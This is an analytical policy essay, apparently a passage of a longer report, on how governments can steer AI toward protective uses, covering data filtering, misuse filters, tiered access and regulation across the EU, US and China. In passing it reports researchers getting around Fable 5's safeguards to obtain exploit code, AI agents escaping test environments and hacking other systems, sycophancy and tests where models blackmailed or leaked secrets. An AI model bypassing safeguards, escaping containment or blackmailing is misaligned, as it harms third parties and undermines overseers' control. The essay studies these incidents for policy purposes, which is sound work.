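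Public money has the least effect where companies already have a strong reason to act. Suppose a government pays for ten tools, eight of which companies would have built that year anyway. It has gained only two tools, so each additional tool costs five times what the budget suggests. ARIA's cancelled competition could have ended this way, because a general model might have done the same job better by the time the winner had trained a specialised one.

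ARIA avoided this because its staff were able and willing to stop a competition just before applications closed. Many public funders would find that embarrassing, or would need permission from several committees. The episode also suggests that subsidies for protective work are better spent on tools, data and repairs that no customer has asked for than on skills that leading models will soon acquire anyway, which can be left to companies. Myers's results add a reason to act early, because training scientists for a neglected field takes time and the companies' models will keep improving in the meantime.

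### Whether protective money also speeds up general AI

Critics of steering object that work on making AI safer often makes it more capable too. Aghion and colleagues' grey patents, such as those for more efficient petrol engines, raise a similar problem. An engine that uses less petrol pollutes less per kilometre, but it also makes petrol cars cheaper to run, so people may buy more of them, and total emissions could rise or fall. Similarly, a method that stops an AI agent from misbehaving could lead more companies to use agents and developers to build stronger ones.

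Safeguarded AI is some direct evidence for the objection. ARIA will publish the programme's tools for anyone to use, and Dalrymple expects AI companies to train new models with them. A program that checks proofs can check whether a model's answer is right in every case, whereas ordinary software tests cover only some cases, and a model can learn to pass them without solving the problem. The tools are therefore valuable for improving a model's reasoning. Dalrymple considers this an advantage because better models will make the tools more useful.

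His case is reasonable for software security. Better proofs should help defenders more than attackers, because an attacker needs only one flaw and a proof can rule out a whole class of them. DARPA showed about a decade ago that formally verified software could be meaningfully secure, and IFP suggested that AI may lower the cost of verification. The advantage disappears if somebody proves the wrong thing. Ammann points out that as machines take over the proofs, trust depends on the requirements and assumptions, which people still have to check.

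The small size of these programmes also limits the harm they can do. If £59 million is too little to steer an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars, it is probably too little to speed it up much. A small programme could still do so if it funded something the companies badly need and have neglected, such as a new source of reliable training feedback. Tools for checking proofs might be one example, although ARIA cancelled its competition because companies were already making quick progress.

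Contestants in the Cyber Challenge used existing general models and did little to improve them, but the systems they built present a different risk. These systems find flaws as well as repair them, and attackers can download the released code. DARPA accepted this risk so that volunteers and small organisations could use the systems for free.

The objection applies most strongly to Genesis. It funds the use of AI to design computer chips, and better chips would make every kind of AI cheaper, including the kinds that worry governments. It also pays for work on fusion power, nuclear reactors and mining, which may be valuable but mostly doesn't protect anyone from AI. Genesis is a programme for beneficial technology in Bostrom's broad sense. Officials who wanted the narrower policy of Sandbrink and colleagues would have to separate projects that reduce a particular risk from those that only speed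 up American science, and the merit review gave them no obvious reason to do so.

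## Can harmful and beneficial AI capabilities be separated?

Reviewers who want to fund only protective projects must be able to tell them from the rest, which is much easier for some technologies than others. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies that states have used as weapons to learn why governments agreed to limit some but not others. They explain much of the difference with two measures. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and integration is how widely armies and the civilian economy use it.

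The difficulty of telling military from civilian technology can change over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, largely because the Soviets launched spacecraft and missiles with the same rockets from the same sites. By the early 1970s space rockets had become larger and took off from well-known launch centres, while missiles were kept in hardened silos. American analysts could now tell the two apart from a distance. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

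Integration matters because inspectors see more than they came to check. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside to see how it is being used. States accept these visits because inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's forces from a nuclear plant. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to sabotage it, but states were much less willing to let rivals inspect satellites, which by the 1980s served ordinary troops, shipping companies and surveyors. The superpowers tried and failed three times to ban anti-satellite weapons.

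Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone" for arms control. They put five technologies in it: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, space technology since 1970 and biology since 1953. States reached only one agreement on any of them, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. Five cases is a small sample, and motor vehicles are weak evidence because states don't appear to have considered limiting them.

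Vaynman and Volpe think AI will probably join this group. Any sign of a military AI system's purpose would be deep in its code, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. Armies and companies will also use AI for so many purposes that states will worry about what else inspectors might learn. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments try to manage how others use AI instead of what AI they have, although governments would then be responding only after the damage was done.

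Integration is less of an obstacle to inspection within a country than under a treaty between rivals, because a government that inspects its own companies has less reason to fear that an enemy will learn its secrets. But integration causes a different problem at home, because the more people use a technology harmlessly, the more good work a poorly targeted restriction stops.

Uses that are hard to tell apart cause trouble in both settings. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, describes how American officials handled this problem. From the 1990s they approved exports of dual-use goods to China for civilian purposes and refused those that would directly and significantly help its military. As Chinese companies, the state and the army became harder to tell apart, officials moved towards restrictions on the whole country. Kot cautions that this is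 a single case. The same could plausibly happen with AI, where officials who can't tell two uses apart may end up restricting both.

### Software, biology and persuasion

The harmful and beneficial uses of AI that finds software flaws are hard to separate. Defenders and attackers search for flaws in the same way, so their uses are hard to tell apart until someone reports a flaw or exploits it. Hospitals, banks and power companies all depend on software, so a broad restriction on this AI would leave many defenders without its help.

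The overlap might eventually favour defenders. Anderljung and Hazell point out that if programmers can write code without flaws, defenders who keep finding and fixing mistakes could one day leave attackers with nothing to exploit. Nobody knows whether this is possible for large programs. If it is, keeping flaw-finding AI from everyone would delay that outcome.

Vaynman and Volpe also rate the military uses of biology as hard to distinguish from the peaceful ones, partly because some of the relevant agents are microscopic and have both kinds of use. Biology was a niche technology until the 1950s, but whole industries have since come to rely on it.

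Even so, biological AI offers two ways to separate harmful capabilities from beneficial ones that software does not. First, dangerous knowledge is a small and specialised part of biology, and most doctors never need to know how a bird flu virus might become airborne. Second, a pathogen designed on a computer can't infect anyone until someone makes it in a laboratory. This is the main argument for exempting purely computational work, as the 2026 American biology policy does.

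Persuasion is the hardest of the three to separate into harmful and beneficial uses. A letter asking for donations to a real charity could be identical to one for a fake charity. Advertisers, politicians and health officials persuade people as part of their work, so a model that could not write persuasively would be much less useful.

Anderljung and Hazell give an example from 2019, when a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to send the state of Idaho 1,001 comments on its Medicaid programme. Officials took the comments seriously until the student told them where they had come from. Each comment alone would have been an ordinary contribution to the debate. The student deceived officials by posing as a thousand people, and no restriction on what a model may write could have detected that.

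The American government responded partly by adding tests meant to block automated submissions to its federal comments website. Anderljung and Hazell similarly suggest that social media companies verify account owners' identities or charge a small fee per account, which would make it harder to pose as thousands of people. Detecting AI-written text was unreliable when they wrote. OpenAI's detector identified 26% of it and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text.

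### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Language models learn most of what they know from enormous collections of text. A developer who removes the documents about a dangerous subject might therefore produce a model that never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Their filter worked in three steps:

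1. An existing AI model read 24,453 documents on sensitive biology and listed their key terms.
2. A simple program searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of documents contained too few to cause concern and went straight into the training data.
3. A small AI classifier, which had learned from about 198,000 labelled examples, read the remaining documents and rejected those that seemed dangerous.

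A stricter version skipped the third step and discarded every document the search had flagged, which was between 8% and 9% of the total. In the last stage of training, adding the classifier cut the share discarded from about 9% to 5%. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computation used to train a model.

O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models' knowledge with an existing set of multiple-choice questions on subjects close to biological weapons, which experts had written so that the answers would be harmless. Anyone who always chose the longest of the four answers would score 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and prepared a harder version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did about as well as chance.

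The filtered models showed no measurable loss on 53 subjects outside biology, including law and history. To check for damage to harmless biology knowledge, the researchers tested the models on school and college biology. They left out virology and medical genomics because those subjects overlap so much with the dangerous material. For example, one question in the weapons-related set is about which viruses are good at carrying genes into cells, which gene therapists also need to know. The experiment therefore does not show how much filtering would hinder the users with the most to lose, such as virologists and vaccine designers.

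Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, which can restore abilities that its developer removed. Models trained on filtered data resisted such training more than ten times longer than models whose developers had tried to suppress the same knowledge after training. O'Brien and colleagues do not claim that this is enough, since a group able to retrain a model could probably keep going for longer. They think the shortage of good training material might be a bigger obstacle.

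A filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied along with a question, which is a weakness if the model can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer who keeps a model on its own machines could use this ability to its advantage, by connecting the filtered model to a library of sensitive research only when a trusted user is asking. Virologists would get the knowledge they need, and nobody could trick the public version into revealing that knowledge, because the model would never have learned it.

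Filtering training data doesn't reliably remove every harmful capability. In earlier experiments, removing abusive text sometimes made models easier to prompt into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can remove precise facts found in relatively few documents, but not general tendencies. If so, it suits virology far better than persuasion, which a model can learn from almost any speech, advertisement or novel. Software attacks probably fall in between. A developer could leave out descriptions of known exploits, but a model that can repair programs may also be able to work out how to attack them.

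Some developers of specialised biological models filter genetic data instead of text. The developers of Evo 2, a 2025 model trained on DNA from every major branch of life, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The model then performed poorly on those viruses, which makes it less useful both for planning an attack and for designing a vaccine against the same virus.

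### Filters and false alarms

A developer that keeps a model on its own machines can also let it learn dangerous things and then screen users' requests and the model's answers. Early filters of this kind were crude. When Anderljung and Hazell wrote in 2023, the filter on OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 blocked harmless requests, such as one for Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat, but users could still get a violent picture by asking for a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid.

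When harmful requests are rare, even a very accurate filter blocks mostly harmless ones. Suppose people send a model a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the rest. It would block 95 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the requests it blocks would be harmless.

Anderljung and Hazell call this problem the misuse-use trade-off, meaning that nearly every attempt to prevent bad uses of AI also hinders good ones. Whether a filter is worthwhile depends on the stakes. This filter does more good than harm only if answering the average harmful request does at least 105 times as much damage as answering a harmless one does good. That would easily be true of requests for help with a pandemic virus, but not of requests for help with an insulting email. A developer could therefore reasonably run a strict filter for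 biology and a loose one, or none, for rudeness.

Reducing false alarms often helps more than catching more harmful requests. If the filter in the example caught 99% of harmful requests instead of 95%, it would stop four more. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests instead of 1%, it would flag about 9,000 fewer, and the break-even point would fall from 105 to about 11.

The developer could also have a weaker model answer the requests that a filter flags, instead of refusing them. Anderljung and Hazell's formula includes how much a restriction changes each use and misuse it affects, as well as how many it affects. Suppose harmless users still get 80% of the value they wanted from the weaker model, while its answers remove 90% of the harm from the other requests. The break-even point then falls from 105 to about 23, although the filter makes as many mistakes as before.

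Anderljung and Hazell add that filters often work best when outsiders don't know the details, just as speed cameras catch more drivers when their locations are secret. But secrecy also hurts honest users. For example, a hospital technician whose question sets off the filter can't find out why, or how to ask it acceptably. People who regularly need to ask suspicious-looking questions would be better off if they could prove who they are.

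### From Claude Mythos Preview to Claude Fable 5

Tiered access is a way to separate harmful and beneficial AI capabilities. In Project Glasswing, a simple version of this, Anthropic let only selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability.

This was a blunt way to restrict hacking, because it also prevented chemists and translators outside the programme from using the model for unrelated work.

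Anthropic changed its approach within about two months, releasing Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. The US government made the company withdraw both models that month, but they returned in under three weeks.

Under Glasswing, Anthropic restricted access by user. With Fable 5, it mainly restricted certain kinds of requests, so chemists and translators could use nearly everything the model offered. The restriction now mostly burdens people whose honest work resembles an attack, such as a freelance tester hired to probe a company's network. Anthropic filtered the dangerous skill rather than removing it from the model, so people are protected only while the filter works and the model's parameters stay private.

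Epoch AI, an outside research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the existing trend, which makes the case for the original restriction look stronger. It was less sure that Mythos was much better in practice at finding flaws, which makes the case look weaker.

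Attackers most need the ability to exploit flaws, so Anthropic had a good reason for caution. But Glasswing's members were there mainly to find and fix flaws, and if older models could have found many of the same ones, privileged access helped them less than the 10,000 flaws they reported would suggest. The seven-month estimate also implies that any restriction on this one model would have a limited effect, because other developers' models would have caught up by about November 2026 if they kept to the trend.

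OpenAI uses tiers for biology too. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a model that OpenAI tested on medicinal chemistry and genomics, and it lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards. It also shows how closely the good and bad uses overlap. In one test of biological and chemical risk, the model must make predictions about the shell of AAV, a virus that doctors use to carry gene therapies into patients' cells. A model that failed this test would be less worrying but also less helpful to gene therapists, which is a good reason to check the user as well as the model.

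Anderljung and Hazell proposed a similar system for programs that search for new drugs. The developer would keep the program on its own machines and block any compound above a set level of predicted toxicity. Scientists who needed such compounds, perhaps to develop an antidote, could apply for approval. The developer would also record who received which results, so that the police could investigate later. Most drug designers would barely notice the restriction, because they are trying to avoid toxic compounds anyway. Somebody could build a similar program from public data, as the researchers who listed 40,000 toxins did, but Anderljung and Hazell think that reducing the number of people capable of causing harm would still help.

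### General models that design proteins

Relatively few people use software that designs proteins or viral DNA, so a government could regulate only these specialised tools, and do so strictly, while leaving almost everyone else alone. This became a less convincing way to avoid the problem of general-purpose models in biology on 24 November 2026, when OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* announced that the company's general models could design protein structures and sequences by reasoning and writing code.

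凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, describes a first experiment in which GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and designed small proteins to attach to them. For one target involved in the immune system, a model first suggested how the two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore suitable shapes. Specialised models supplied the sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and chose which candidates to test. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets, including at least one for each target.

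The second experiment started from existing antibodies and similar proteins. In one group of 182, 70% of the redesigned parts that grip the target worked. Of the 272 antibody fragments in another group, 66% could still attach.

Specialised software remained ahead in some respects. RFdiffusion, a leading protein-design model, had a reported success rate of 19% in its original paper, though comparing results from separate experiments gives only a rough guide. On a computer-based test of protein design, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. But 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the test's requirements, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's, though nobody has yet confirmed that result in a laboratory.

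A rule about specialised tools would have had some effect on the first experiment, which relied on them for two important steps, but it would not have covered the general model that did the rest. The internal model's score suggests that general models will need less specialised help in future. A developer could leave certain viruses out of a specialised model's training data, as with Evo 2, but a general model could still acquire some of the missing skill in another way.

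Regulators could instead write the rule around an ability, covering any model that scored above a certain level on a test of protein design. This would include general models, so the regulator would need filters or tiers to avoid restricting everything else those models do. Filters are at least promising in biology, because users usually have to specify what a protein should attach to, and a cancer cell is a different target from a part of the body that a poison would attack. Filters would have more trouble with charity fraud, because a fake charity may ask a model for the same letter as a real one.

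### Whether safety and capability rise together

Steering also depends on whether developers can make AI safer without making it more capable to the same degree. If every gain in safety came from a general gain in capability, funding safety research would amount to funding AI research in general. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for such a connection in the models of the time. They combined the results of 12 ordinary tests, on subjects from mathematics to medicine, into a single capability score for each of 26 chat models. Then they calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each of many safety tests. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical, 0 that they were unrelated, and −1 that one was the reverse of the other.

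Scores on about half of the safety tests closely tracked model capability. The correlation was 0.82 for a test of everyday ethical knowledge and 0.81 for one that checks whether models repeat common misconceptions. A developer could therefore raise its safety scores by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, a practice called "safetywashing". Scores on several bias tests had little relation to capability.

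Other kinds of safety got worse as models improved. More capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and avoiding such flattery. They also had more knowledge that might help someone build biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks, with correlations of −0.81 to −0.88 between capability and the absence of such knowledge. Ren and colleagues concluded that AI does not necessarily become safer as it becomes more capable, but their figures describe conventionally trained models. O'Brien and colleagues later separated general ability from dangerous biological knowledge, at least in small models, by changing the training data.

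Later studies have mostly examined how models behave, and they find a weaker connection with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) reported a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general quality and their safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models compared and among the most inclined to dangerous behaviour, while Claude 4 Sonnet was nearly as capable and much safer. *HEARSAYBENCH* (October 2026) compared 15 models in scenarios about human rights. GPT-6.1 Sol was clearly the most capable, but it scored barely higher on avoiding harm than Kimi K2.6, a much weaker model.

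These results suggest that developers' choices affect safety in ways that model size alone does not, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to fund safety work. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, similarly found that training aimed at safe behaviour reduced agents' weaknesses substantially more than would be expected from general improvement.

Single tests can be badly misleading, though. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four safety tests for agents, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One test asks a model to judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Its results had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge under one scoring method but only 0.16 under another. The test's main score also rewards excessive suspicion. A program that always answered "unsafe", which would block everyone if used as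 a filter, would have beaten five of the 21 models, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

Small samples also gave misleading results. Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing to do harm when they had seven models, but it disappeared when they had 18. In fictional scenarios that pushed models towards blackmail or leaking secrets, more capable models at first seemed to behave worse, but the correlation shrank from about −0.45 across 21 models to −0.16 across 40. Ren and colleagues had only 26 chat models, so their moderate correlations may also weaken or disappear with more models, although their very strong ones are much less likely to be due to chance.

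Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who creates a safety test report how closely its scores track capability. A public funder could require the same of applicants and pay only for improvements beyond what a larger model would bring anyway. The funder would need to repeat the calculation regularly, because a test that separates safety from capability in one generation of models may not do so in the next.

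## Can selective AI rules keep pace and hold across borders?

A law that relies on a test of AI models can go out of date as fast as the test does. Governments have nevertheless begun to write selective rules for AI, though they differ in what they classify. The European Union classifies uses of AI. The United States has tried to classify models before release and customers who rent computing power. China plans to classify technologies.

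| | What the rule sorts | Who decides | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Uses of AI | The seller first, then national regulators or the European Commission | Over three years from proposal to law |
| US release controls | Models by hacking skill; users by nationality or by name | The National Security Agency, the Commerce Department and White House offices | Immediate effect; export controls lifted after 18 days |
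| US chip rule | Data centres' customers, by nationality and amount of computing power | The Commerce Department | Four years after the first controls on AI chips |
| China's draft list | 23 technologies | The commerce ministry | Still a draft |

### Europe's rules on uses

The EU's AI Act (2024) bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It also forbids employers to infer workers' emotions with AI, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act does not count tiredness as an emotion, so a camera in a lorry cab may check whether the driver is falling asleep but not whether the driver is angry.

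A longer list of uses counts as high-risk, including hiring, school admissions, credit scoring and border control. Companies may sell AI for these uses if they manage the risks, keep records and let people oversee the system. The seller makes the initial judgment about whether its product is high-risk. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but one that only removes duplicate applications usually isn't.

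Regulators can apply these categories without predicting everything a model might do, because companies tell their customers what their software is for. Criminals do not disclose what they use it for, and neither list includes breaking into computers or designing pathogens. The Act also excludes military uses.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Lawmakers then had to add a chapter on general-purpose models, under which any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk. As a result, the Act deals with hacking and weapons mainly through a rule about models, although it began as a law about uses.

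The bans took effect in February 2025, and the high-risk rules were due in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Under its proposal, the rules would apply by December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and by August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. On that timetable, software that ranks job applicants would come under the rules more than six years after the Commission first proposed them.

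The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026), it can evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's first big cases may have little to do with the listed uses. Reuters reported in December 2026, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

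The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) says some lawyers doubt that the Act covers such tests, because it exempts research. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could argue that the tests became real-world testing when the agents entered somebody else's network.

### The American release controls of June 2026

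President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), tries to speed up some uses of AI and restrain others. Agencies must help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, and they must look for grant money for AI that detects software flaws. Prosecutors must prioritize cases where someone uses AI to break into computers.

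The order relies on a voluntary framework for the models themselves. Officials design a classified test of hacking skill, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom they choose together with the government. A rejected draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The section on the framework states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

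Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the department's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody, including Americans.

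The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it then ran the same tasks on other models. Several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit.

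Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the work. If the result is right, the order was both too broad and too narrow, because it stopped translators and chemists from using Fable 5 while leaving attackers free to get the same help from GPT-5.5. Officials may have feared that the method would unlock more dangerous skills, but Anthropic reported that nobody had found a technique that broadly unlocked them.

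The dispute ended when Anthropic trained a new filter, which blocks the Amazon method more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Selected American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved them on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Officials did not publish the criteria they applied. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found that the government had not disclosed the order, its reasons or its legal basis, though Bloomberg published a copy of the letter four days after Anthropic received it. The most likely legal basis was a 2018 export-control law that lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence. The department has often used such letters to stop chip sales to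 particular Chinese customers, but never to cover all foreigners worldwide.

OpenAI had a similar experience two weeks later, when two White House offices asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request before a launch. OpenAI began with a small group of partners on 26 June. The administration would approve customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, but nobody outside knew what made a customer eligible. OpenAI complied but objected to making the arrangement a long-term default.

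The general release followed on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had lifted its restrictions, but a White House official said that companies did not need the government's permission and that it gave none. That may be legally correct, but a company that had just seen a competitor lose its two best models had good reason to treat the request as an order.

In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. The administration had reportedly finished its framework in early August but still had not published it in mid-October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. The administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information's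 *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

Officials have some reason to keep the test secret, since developers could train a model to do badly on questions they had seen, but that does not explain why they also withhold the rules on who decides, how to appeal and how long a restriction can last. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an earlier article for the Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning think tank, Conner imagined an administration secretly giving one party's national committee an advanced model before an election and refusing it to the other. He accepted that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate, but nobody outside the government can tell without published criteria.

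These controls also apply only when a developer wants to release something. According to OpenAI's investigation in August, a research model it had never released was mainly responsible for its agents' break-in at the AI company Hugging Face.

### Three bills in Congress

A law could supply the missing procedure. Just before the action against Anthropic, another Just Security analysis argued that compulsory permits would require a statute and that courts would quickly stop any attempt to impose them without one. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a transparent process set by Congress.

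Three main proposals were before Congress on 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All of them would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws. They therefore draw the line around models, and differ in when the government could act and what it could demand:

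- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm outsiders in ways nobody intended. Officials could also limit how fast capabilities grow.

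The SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering unreleased models like the one that attacked Hugging Face, because its evaluators would already be on site. Its power over the growth of AI capabilities also resembles the limits on general AI that Aguirre and others want. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

A regulator would also need a way to choose which models to examine. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* recommends using any threshold, whether of computing power or test scores, to select models for closer study, not to define danger. Ball's example of reasoning models shows why the regulator would also need authority to re-examine models after further training and to change its criteria.

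Officials could publish criteria like Anthropic's proposed scale for safeguard failures without revealing a secret test. The scale rates a bypass by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it requires and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon method would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's comparison with Kimi K2.7 holds.

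### Remote use of American chips

After the American government restricted sales of AI chips to China in 2022, Chinese developers could still rent time on them in data centres elsewhere. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). The government took four years to close this gap. It had also eased its restrictions in January 2026, when it promised to consider some chip sales to China case by case instead of presuming refusal.

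The rule sorts customers by nationality and by how much computing power they use. A Chinese customer's purpose, whether designing antibiotics or training a hacking agent, does not affect whether the data centre needs a licence, although officials might consider it when they decide on the application. The rule therefore acts more like a limit on one country's AI than a selective rule. Kot described the same drift in earlier controls on exports to China.

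It may cause a real delay. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. That would add about six months per release, compared with the 19 days for which Fable 5 was unavailable. The sources may have an interest in the policy, and total loss of access is unlikely.

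Some of the chips will probably reach China anyway. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing in December that he now believes smugglers are moving computers containing the company's chips, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. Chinese developers can also save computing power through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The rule also cannot affect models that have already been trained.

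### China's draft list of technologies

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. Its commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft distinguishes technology that leaves the country from services that foreigners use remotely. A company would need permission to install a restricted model on a server abroad, but not to let foreigners use the same model through a website, app or programming interface.

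Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and further open-source exports would get simplified licensing. This loosens the rules where misuse is harder to stop, because a company can cut off a website's users but not people who have downloaded its model. The exemption makes more sense as industrial policy. China's 2025 plan for global AI governance promotes open-source communities across borders, and free models attract foreign users whom Chinese companies might not otherwise reach.

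Like the American list of 15 dangerous agents, China's list will be easy to check but won't cover anything left off it. China has at least avoided a long wait, because companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

### What happened to encryption in the 1990s

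The best-known attempt to keep software inside a country's borders was the American restriction on exporting encryption. In the early 1990s, American law treated strong encryption as a munition, and software companies could generally export only products with short keys, often 40 bits. Americans could use 128-bit keys at home, which were vastly harder to break because each additional bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try.

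In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released a free program called PGP that gave anyone strong encryption for email. Copies soon appeared abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether to prosecute Zimmermann, then dropped the case in 1996. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, which could legally be exported, and volunteers overseas scanned the pages. The government largely abandoned its controls on exporting encryption in 2000.

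Anyone determined to encrypt could do so throughout this period. But the controls did affect ordinary people, who used whatever encryption came with their web browser and often got the weak international version. In 2015, after the policy had ended, researchers discovered that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using the old export-grade keys, because programmers had never removed them.

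Model parameters are also a file, which a developer can publish in an afternoon, but running a large model takes hardware, which can't be published. Moonshot published the parameters of its Kimi K3 in July 2026, 11 days after announcing it, and recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it. A foreign intelligence service can meet that requirement more easily than a small hospital can. A model that stays on its developer's machines does not cross the border at all. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work, but only at the right points in the supply chain.

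Any American rule against publishing model weights would also face court challenges. In a 2000 case about encryption, a federal appeals court held that the constitutional right to free speech protects source code. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether this right also protects a model's weights, which are billions of numbers that no person wrote. Thorlin (2026) finds in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

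### Chinese open-weight models in American companies

AI technology now flows into the United States as well as out of it. The Republican chairs of two House committees reported in November 2026 that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor as the chairs' examples. The chairs want to keep these models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and warn that removing them later would take years.

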